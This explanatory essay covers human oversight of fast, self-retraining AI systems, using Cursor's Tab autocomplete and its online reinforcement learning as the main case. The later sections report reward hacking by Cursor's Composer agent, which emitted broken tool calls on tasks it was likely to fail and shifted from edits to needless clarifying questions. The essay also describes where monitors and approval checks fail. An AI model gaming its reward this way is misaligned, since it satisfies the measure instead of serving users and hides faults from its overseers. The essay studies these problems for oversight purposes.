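# Oversight and auditing of high-speed, continuously self-optimising AI decision-making

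## What does it mean to oversee a system that decides fast and keeps changing itself?

Overseeing an AI system means that people find out how it behaves, judge whether that behaviour is acceptable, and correct or stop the system when it is not. With ordinary software, they can work at their own pace because the program stays the same while they test it, release it and read the complaints. But some AI systems make thousands of decisions per second and retrain on the results, so a new version may replace the old one before anyone has looked closely at either. Electronic trading firms met the problem of speed decades ago and left a long record of failures. Systems that retrain themselves this quickly are newer, and one of the best-described cases is a tool that completes programmers' lines of code.

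### The decision, update and oversight loops

Overseeing such a system involves three loops of different lengths. In the *decision loop*, the system takes an input and acts on it, often within milliseconds. In the slower *update loop*, it uses the results of its decisions to change its own parameters, rules or prompts. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts; a prompt is the text given to a language model as instructions. In the *oversight loop*, people use tools to help them notice a problem, judge it and intervene.

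Oversight weakens when its loop is slower than the decision loop or the update loop. If a system makes $r$ decisions per second and its overseers need $T$ seconds to notice a fault, understand it and act, the system makes $r \times T$ further decisions with the fault in place. If the system updates before the overseers finish examining it, the version they examined is no longer running. Their finding may well still hold, since a single update usually changes a model only a little, but small changes can add up over many updates. The overseers would have to check whether the finding still holds, which also takes time.

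A slow oversight loop is not dangerous in itself. Nearly every automatic system acts faster than its supervisors, and people tolerate that where a single error does little harm and is easy to undo. A programmer can spot a bad code suggestion at a glance, but a bad order on a stock exchange may lose money that nobody can get back. People can also do part of the oversight in advance by building in automatic limits that act as fast as the system does.

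### Speed, volume and self-modification

Talk of "fast AI" tends to run speed, volume and self-modification together, though each can occur alone.

A car's airbag controller must decide within hundredths of a second whether a jolt is a crash, but it may fire only once in the life of the car, or never, and its rule stays as the manufacturer shipped it. Nobody can approve the firing beforehand, but engineers can spend years testing the rule. An insurer that recalculates several million premiums once a year by a fixed formula has only volume to deal with. Staff can't read every result, but nothing takes effect for weeks, so they can check a sample and hold back the whole batch if the sample looks wrong.

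Self-modification without high speed is rarer. Some clinical trials that use adaptive randomisation enrol a few patients a week, and as results come in, an algorithm changes the odds that the next patient will receive one treatment or the other. A committee has time to read every case file, but it cannot rely on last month's assessment of the odds because they have since changed.

The combination is harder to oversee than the list suggests, because a system that keeps changing itself undermines the remedies for both volume and speed. Sampling works only if the sample and the remainder came from the same system, and advance testing works only if the rule that engineers tested is the rule that will run.

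### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and Tab is its autocomplete feature. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. According to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), it should keep working as before. The published figures on Tab all predate the new name.

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts their next action. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction as grey text. According to Cursor's *Tab completion* help page, pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, while pressing Escape or continuing to type rejects it. Programmers can also accept a suggestion word by word. The prediction has to appear between keystrokes. For Fusion, a Tab model from early 2025, Cursor reported a median server time of 260 milliseconds, down from 475 for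 the first model in March 2024.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post of 12 September 2025 by three of the company's researchers, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives the fullest account of the update loop. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains a model by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others.) The post addresses the problem of unwanted suggestions, which distract the programmer. Often no model, however capable, could know what the programmer will do next, and in those cases Tab should show nothing.

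One known solution is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, fed 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a small statistical model, and skipped the suggestion when the resulting score fell below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to hold back, and they did it through the reward. In their worked illustration an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

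$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion yields an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing; at 10%, the average is −0.15. A model trained to maximise this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection set the threshold at any chosen $t$. For instance, rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 set it at 40%.

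The 25% figure is an example, and the reward in actual use also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. This design is harder for an overseer to inspect than Copilot's older filter, which compared a score with a cut-off that anyone with access could read, along with the score itself. In Tab, the cut-off exists only as a tendency spread across the model's parameters. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model has learned to represent the chance of acceptance internally, but they leave that to the training process.

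To turn rewards into a better model they use a policy gradient method. A *policy* here is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in each state $s$ of the user's code. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for that probability, $\theta$ for the parameters, $R$ for the reward and $J$ for its average. The policy gradient theorem, in its standard form, states that

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

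The left side is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the average reward. The right side is an average that engineers can estimate from real use. They take the suggestions that users saw, note which ones they accepted, and make each action more or less probable according to its reward.

The average on the right holds only for actions drawn from the current policy, which is why Tab's update loop is so short. Each update makes the existing data out of date, and collecting new data requires putting the new model in front of users and watching what they do. Frequent deployment is therefore part of the training method. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a *checkpoint* (one saved version of the model, which serves users until an update replaces it) and collect the data for the next step. They considered this slow enough to be worth improving.

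Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, or about 4,600 decisions per second, counting decisions to show nothing. With 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, the system made about 25 to 33 million decisions between one checkpoint and the next. These are averages, so busy hours must run higher. They also assume that every request goes to the newest checkpoint, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the share that does. If the people responsible for Tab needed an eight-hour working day to notice a fault, understand it and intervene, the system would make about 133 million decisions in that time, and the checkpoint in service would be four or five versions later than the one in which they first saw the fault.

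The method worked by its own measure. The model it produced made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from dropping suggestions that users did not want.

It is unclear how far the September 2025 figures still hold in late 2026. In February 2026 Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote in *The third era of AI software development* that most Cursor users never touch the Tab key any more. In March 2025 the editor had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as users of agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole tasks; less than a year later it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. This suggests that Tab now handles fewer requests, though the drop is probably not proportional, because Tab runs on every keystroke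 whether or not the programmer accepts its suggestions. The figures are best read as a well-documented snapshot of what such a system can do.

Composer, the model behind Cursor's own agent, is the slower case because it edits files and runs commands over longer tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new checkpoint could come as often as every five hours. The company tests each checkpoint before release and has caught the model exploiting gaps in its reward.

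### Which systems learn while in use

Most AI products do not work like this. A conversation with a typical chatbot does not change the model's parameters, although the provider may later use the transcript to train a successor. Jackson and colleagues called their approach to Tab unusual. They wrote that most other providers of large language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and give users a new model only in named releases every few months.

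Copilot is a good comparison because its "next edit suggestions" do nearly the same job as Tab. GitHub launched the feature in February 2025 and replaced its model in April, May and November that year. Its engineers train dozens of candidates a month, but none of the nearly thirty they tested over the summer was good enough to replace the May model. At Tab's pace, there would have been more than two thousand checkpoints from May to November.

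GitHub's model and Tab differ in how users' reactions are used, as well as in how often they are updated. GitHub trained its model on editing sessions recorded by staff volunteers, then with reinforcement learning in which another large model graded the suggestions. Candidates first had to pass offline tests and a period of use by GitHub's own engineers. The most promising ones then handled a small percentage of real requests, where GitHub measured how often users accepted or hid the suggestions. People used those measurements to help decide what to ship, whereas the reactions of Tab's users feed directly into its next set of parameters.

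Many systems fall between these two designs. Some recommendation and advertising systems retrain on new clicks during the day. An assistant that saves notes about its user and reads them in later conversations also has a modest update loop, because its prompt changes with experience even though its parameters stay fixed. A product can also move from one design to the other. GitHub was already exploring suggestions that adapt to each programmer's habits of accepting, dismissing or ignoring them. An overseer therefore has to find out what changes in a given system, how often it changes, and whether a person decides on the changes.

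### Monitoring, audit and the place of people

*Monitoring* is continuous observation of a running system that can raise an alert. An *audit* is a systematic examination, usually after the fact, of whether a system met stated requirements. Some requirements suit one much better than the other. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents tools for auditing historical logs offline and for monitoring systems at runtime. One of its example rules forbids a system to process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation, and a monitor can detect a breach the moment it happens. Another rule requires that a valid invoice, once received, must eventually be paid. A monitor may have nothing to report on this rule for months, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid, so the framework allows a verdict that a rule is neither satisfied nor violated yet. An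 auditor working from the closed books of a past year can determine whether the invoice was paid.

Alamdari and colleagues also distinguish monitoring from intervention. A plain monitor detects a violation and leaves the response to others, so it completes only the first step of the oversight loop unless someone acts on its alert. An intervening monitor predicts a violation and alters the system's inputs or replaces its output before the harm occurs.

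Monitoring Tab could mean tracking its acceptance rate minute by minute and alerting an engineer when it drops. An audit could check a month of logs for suggestions that broke a written rule, such as a ban on copying passwords from one file into another. At 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, that month would cover 360 to 480 versions of the model, and a clean result for one version would be only indirect evidence about the others.

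A person can oversee a running system in two ways. A *human in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect, as in the $10,000 rule. A *human on the loop* supervises and can intervene but does not approve each decision. Truell's account of programming is an example of work moving from the first towards the second. He wrote that agents working alongside a programmer keep that person in the loop at every step. The newer cloud agents work alone for hours on their own virtual machines and return with logs, video recordings and previews, so the programmer reviews the finished piece rather than each step. By February 2026, such agents created 35% of the code changes that Cursor merged into its own products.

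Tab has a human in the loop for each suggestion, because no suggested code enters a file until a programmer accepts it. But the programmer never sees the suggestions that the model withheld or what it showed to everybody else, and can influence the next checkpoint only through a keystroke that the training process counts as a reward. A fault that shows up only as a pattern across millions of suggestions could pass every individual approval, so somebody has to look for it across the whole system.

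## How much can people review, and how fast can they react?

A reviewer who checks one decision a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 480. Cursor's Tab makes about 4,600 decisions per second, so it makes that many in about a tenth of a second. Checking them all would take about 830,000 reviewers every day. In practice, people review a small sample and use statistics to infer what they can about the rest.

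### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer examines $n$ decisions drawn at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$. By this approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ when $n$ random samples contain no failures. A day of 480 reviews with no failures gives a bound of about 0.6%. At Jackson and colleagues' figure of 400 million requests a day, that bound allows up to 2.5 million failures daily.

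| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Time for one reviewer | Tab's daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63 working days | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 25 working years | 400 |

One failure among the samples raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a reviewer who finds a single bad case in 3 million must review 4.7 million to reach the same bound of one in a million. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm, since four hundred leaked passwords a day would be far more serious than four hundred clumsy suggestions.

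Frequent updates shrink the sample further. If a checkpoint serves users for two hours, one reviewer has time to check 120 decisions. That puts the bound at 2.5%, or about 830,000 of the 33 million decisions made in that time. To rule out a rate of one in a million before the next update, the company would need 25,000 people reviewing at once. Pooling reviews from many checkpoints produces a bigger sample, but the bound then applies to the average across those versions, so months of clean reviews of earlier versions can obscure a new fault in the latest one.

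All this assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only a share $s$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, and at $s = 0.5$ they must review twice as many cases to reach the same bound. Reviewers also often have no right answer to compare with. For example, a suggested line of code may look fine and break the program a week later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing "ground truth" among the barriers to monitoring. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops with practitioners and 87 papers.

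Rao and colleagues report that human-driven monitoring is difficult to scale alongside rapid rollouts, but they give no official figure for how much to review. They also leave open how often to monitor (one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

### Choosing which decisions to review

A simple random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection. The rule of three applies directly, and reviewers don't need a theory of what might go wrong. But it often misses rare or concentrated faults. If a fault spoils one suggestion in 10,000, a day's sample of 480 has less than a 5% chance of containing any of the 40,000 bad suggestions. If the fault affects only a programming language that makes up 0.1% of requests, the sample will probably contain nothing in that language.

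Stratified sampling ensures that small groups get reviewed by dividing the traffic beforehand, say by language, and sampling from each part. With ten languages and 48 reviews for each, finding no faults in a language shows only that its fault rate is probably below about 6%. The estimate for the whole system usually gets less precise, because the common languages receive fewer reviews than their share of the traffic. The method also depends on choosing the right groups. If a fault appears only in very long files, whatever the language, dividing by language leaves it as rare within each group as it was in the traffic.

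In risk-based sampling, reviewers check the decisions where they expect trouble, such as suggestions that touch passwords or payment code. They will usually find more serious failures per hour this way, but they miss failures nobody thought of as risky, and they cannot infer anything from a clean result about the decisions they left out. They can partly fix this by giving every decision some known chance of selection, higher for the risky ones, and weighting the results to match. The resulting estimate is unstable, however, since a single failure in the low-risk group may then represent hundreds of thousands of decisions. In a system that retrains itself, the risk score also becomes outdated, because it reflects the faults of checkpoints that no longer run.

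Reviewing a mixture of risky and random cases seems sensible. An overseer might use 360 of the day's 480 reviews on risky cases and 120 on random ones. The random reviews support only a weak bound, but they offer the best chance of finding a fault nobody foresaw. Detecting faults that exist only in the aggregate, such as a slight tilt towards one vendor's software library, still requires counts over all traffic.

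### Events that end before anyone can react

Sampling is slow and happens after the fact, whereas a person watching the system could step in when something goes visibly wrong. But Tab makes 4,600 more decisions before an engineer can press a stop button one second after an alert, and 2.8 million if the engineer first spends ten minutes working out whether the alert is genuine.

The best-known measurements of events at this speed come from the stock market. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or about 14 per trading day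 across the market.

Events became much more frequent as durations fell below human reaction times, and the distribution of their sizes changed. The sizes of longer events roughly followed a power law, a pattern common in financial markets in which large moves are rare but not vanishingly rare. The power law stopped fitting below a duration of about 650 to 950 milliseconds, depending on whether the event was a crash or a spike. Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that the king is under attack. They concluded that the market passes from a mixed regime of people and machines to one of machines alone. To explain this, they proposed a model in which many fast algorithms choose from a small set of strategies, so that many use the same one and move the price at the same time.

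The counts are much more reliable than the explanation. The price data did not identify who traded, so Johnson and colleagues could show that their model fits the pattern but not that crowds of algorithms caused it. Two later analyses suggest other causes. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), studied the most volatile months of the same period and blamed market rules, in particular a type of order that sweeps through the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices on others. Braun and colleagues, in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), found that in at least 60% of such events a single order, which a person could have sent, caused the largest part of the price change.

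For oversight, the duration of these events matters more than their cause. Even if human mistakes started all of them, no human could have stopped one once it had begun. Longer failures leave time to act, but people who notice a problem still have to work out what is wrong. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault.

### What happens to attention

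Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people don't work equally well all day. The calculations so far don't account for this.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times per half-hour it jumped two steps, and people had to report these jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it occurred within the first hour.

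Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who hardly ever find anything learn to give up sooner and say no.

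Other psychologists disputed part of this. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely vanished when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses were motor errors by people used to pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that a correction button did not solve the problem with harder, baggage-like images. An undo option is easy to add and worth having, but reviewing AI decisions is probably closer to the harder task. Failures at one in 10,000 are also a hundred times rarer than the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment. The results can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but there is no obvious reason why detection would improve.

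A reviewer of AI output usually sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection watchdog for EU institutions, cites one experiment as a warning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it,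 even though these specialists could see every image and read it without help.

### Approval fatigue

These experiments predate AI agents, which commonly ask for permission before a risky step. Their users are in the position of Mackworth's observers, but also have a job to finish. People who answer many such requests stop paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Neither figure alone is strong evidence that users are inattentive, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them.

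The August 2026 post also describes an experiment that avoids this problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a practice environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

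These results call for caution. Anthropic commissioned the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hasty to begin with, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Still, the testers missed so many commands that, even allowing for these caveats, permission requests are unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. This fits how people behave outside the laboratory, where, as of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

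At this catch rate ($s = 0.136$), ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 22 million clean reviews, rather than the 3 million needed if reviewers caught every failure. Reviewers whose only task is to review would surely do better than testers who also have code to write, but an overseer cannot say how much better without measuring $s$.

### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, beyond causing fatigue, "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over in the rare case that requires it. Mitchell and colleagues contend that the design of agents makes this worse. Users have to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same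 time, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, in a form suited to its own processing. Users therefore take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they write less code themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to notice when it is wrong.

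Their last step matters most for a system that retrains itself. If developers train a model on approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, then training rewards confident output that is easy to skim. Such output makes people even less careful, so each round of approvals is worse evidence than the last. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Here the reward is unreliable because it depends on a human judge. The same could happen with Tab, since a programmer who accepts a plausible but wrong line gives the model the same reward as one who accepts a right one, and the next checkpoint may be two hours away.

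Decades of experiments support the claim that people lose attention within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies in other fields, developers' own accounts and early work such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot, none of which measures how well anyone supervises an agent after a year of doing so. They call the training loop a potential one, and nobody has yet shown it operating in a deployed system.

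They also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to form settled habits. The second point is stronger for fast-updating systems, because learning when to trust a tool takes experience with it, which is hard to gain when the model changes during the day.

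They propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers can make users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents the anchoring seen in the mammogram study. They can also require explicit verification before consequential steps, or have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so that related changes appear together. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly work without AI to keep their skills. They can also give the overseer's job to someone who doesn't gain from an approval, and drop productivity targets that punish careful reading. Mackworth's results support the rotations, since his observers largely kept their performance when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests.

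One proposal is to measure the missing quantity $s$ by planting known errors, or canaries, in the agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If an overseer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the rule-of-three bound should be multiplied by about 1.7. Planting errors also makes failures less rare, which should counter the effect that Wolfe and colleagues found. But real failures may be subtler than the ones a supervisor thinks to plant, in which case the correction would be too small.

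Most of these measures slow down reviewing. If writing down an independent judgement doubles the time per decision, the number of decisions reviewed each day falls from 480 to 240. That is worthwhile for bank transfers but unworkable for autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and records of how long each overseer spends on a decision amount to workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for other purposes.

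### The human oversight duty in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.

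The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed it after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Code completion and share trading, the two main examples of high-speed decision-making, are not listed in Annex III, so the duty probably does not cover them at all.

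For the systems it covers, Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly avoids the impossible demand that a human be in the loop for every decision. A bank that scores 50,000 loan applications a day would need over a hundred people to spend a minute on each, and Article 14 does not require this. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

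The article does less to ensure that the oversight works. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness offers only modest protection if experienced radiologists still follow a wrong suggestion half the time. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors and no limit on how many decisions each overseer handles. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without anyone ever testing whether the overseer notices faults.

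The EDPS offers a stricter standard, though not as legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should presume that the decision is automated and design its safeguards accordingly. One of the EDPS's examples is a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge or release a suspect, but they often followed the score. Under the EDPS's presumption, the police could not have treated the officers' final say as the safeguard.

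### Supervising policies and exceptions instead

Many people accept all of the above but conclude that humans should set the rules and review only the unusual cases the system brings them, rather than judge single decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this approach to agents. It argues that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them, so people should decide at defined intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also allows looser approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

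There is some evidence that people are better at reviewing whole plans than individual actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, so they evidently read the plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, however, and the figure doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans. Users also move towards supervision on their own as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after some 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible,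 but the data don't show how often users should have stepped in and didn't.

The weak point of supervision by exception is the choice of exceptions, which something other than a person has to make at machine speed. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the idea that a system will hand over control in atypical situations. A system may be badly wrong without registering any uncertainty, or may register it but have no mechanism for passing the case on. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it had no exception to report. The number of exceptions can also be a problem. If monitors flag just one in 1,000 of Tab's decisions, people have 400,000 cases a day to review. However, a good filter makes real failures more common among the cases people see, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people should then miss fewer of them.

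The supervisor's powers also matter. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by how much a person's answer can change the computation. In the weakest, trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. Someone who watches a dashboard for hours in this role is doing essentially the same task as Mackworth's participants. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues expect such a passive role to be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue, or a lack of courage to press the button. Their work is an analysis and not an experiment, but it gives reason to doubt that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop cures inattention.

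Rapid updates make earned autonomy particularly difficult because it depends on a record of reliability, and Tab's record belongs to checkpoints the company has already replaced. An overseer who relaxed the rules after a month of good behaviour would be trusting a version of the model that was not in use for most of that month. The Singapore proposal can work here only if trust is based on something that persists across updates, such as the training procedure and the tests each checkpoint must pass, or if the looser rules lapse when behaviour changes.

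Supervising policies scales better, because the number of human decisions doesn't grow with the traffic. The people responsible for Tab can spend a week debating the reward for an accepted suggestion, or a ban on copying passwords between files, and what they decide applies to billions of decisions. They can also choose which actions are too harmful to permit at any speed. But a written policy only specifies what the model should do, and the next checkpoint may depart from it even if the policy hasn't changed.

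## Why does behaviour drift, in one process and across many?

Suppose users accept 38% of a system's suggestions one week and 30% the next. The drop alone does not identify what has drifted. Users may be sending different inputs, the correct answers to the same inputs may have changed, or the system's policy (the rule that turns inputs into actions) may have changed. When a system retrains on its own results, a change in its policy can also cause the other two changes.

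### Inputs, answers and policy

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct answer to it and $a$ what the system does. The results depend on how often each input occurs, $P(x)$, which answer is correct for it, $P(y \mid x)$, and the policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the standard terms *covariate shift* for a change in $P(x)$ and *concept shift* for a change in $P(y \mid x)$.

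Covariate shift could happen to Tab if a large company whose engineers write Rust code adopted the editor, and Rust's share of suggestions rose from 10% to 50%. If users accept 20% of suggestions in Rust and 40% in other languages, the overall acceptance rate falls from 38% to 30%, although neither the checkpoint nor the right completion for any given file has changed.

Concept shift would occur if a popular software library renamed one of its functions overnight. Programmers would begin their lines as before and Tab would offer the same completions, but those using the function's old name would now break the program.

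A model's policy can change without any event outside the company. For example, a new checkpoint may make no suggestion in a file where the old one made one, even though the file and its correct continuation are the same. This change was deliberate in Tab's September 2025 model, which made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor.

Engineers can isolate a policy change by running the old and new checkpoints on the same saved inputs. Covariate and concept shift are harder to isolate because they happen among the users. These two kinds of shift also need different responses. More training on Rust, for example, would not help with the renamed function. Neither kind of shift would explain a checkpoint that has learned an undesirable behaviour.

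### How optimisation changes the policy

The update loop exists to change the policy, so a policy change is not a fault in itself. The unwanted changes come from the reward, which only measures what people want and does so imperfectly. Write the reward for an action as

$$R = V + E$$

where $V$ is the action's real value to the user and $E$ is the error in measuring it. Training raises the average of $R$, and nothing in the policy gradient distinguishes a rise in $V$ from a rise in $E$. An action with low value and a large positive error may be so rare at first that nobody notices it. But each update makes it more common, so a gap in the reward that did no harm in January can dominate the system's behaviour by March.

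Cursor's agent model, Composer, provides two well-documented cases. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. In their post on the model, Jackson and colleagues report that they originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Discarding an example has the same effect on training as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a task that the model completes 20% of the time, a valid attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Training makes the failing attempts less probable, and because the probabilities must add up to one, invalid calls become more probable even though they never earn a positive reward. On a task with an 80% success rate, a valid attempt earns 0.6 on average and the problem disappears.

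Jackson and colleagues observed this pattern in Composer, which produced broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed it by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, which is never better than trying. They do not say how they found the problem, but a broken call leaves an error in the logs, so counting these errors would reveal it.

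In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. That is often the right choice, since requests can be ambiguous and users dislike an agent that rushes to change their files. A sound reward would at some point start to favour editing over asking another question. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk, this one never did, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if they had not caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

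The fault was in the ratio of questions to edits, so a reviewer could have read and approved every question without noticing the fault. Both cases also resemble Tab's reward, but Tab's designers wanted the model to hold back when it was likely to be wrong, whereas Composer's designers created two ways of holding back by accident.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because every step from collecting data to computing the reward may contain a gap. But they argue that it is also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, with no check on that score outside the benchmark. Real users with work to do "are less forgiving", so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition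 leads to a better model.

The last claim is true, but its condition failed in both of Composer's hacks. Needless questions presumably annoyed the people who received them, but their annoyance did not lower the reward enough to affect the next checkpoint. That hack ended because staff were tracking the editing rate and understood what its fall meant.

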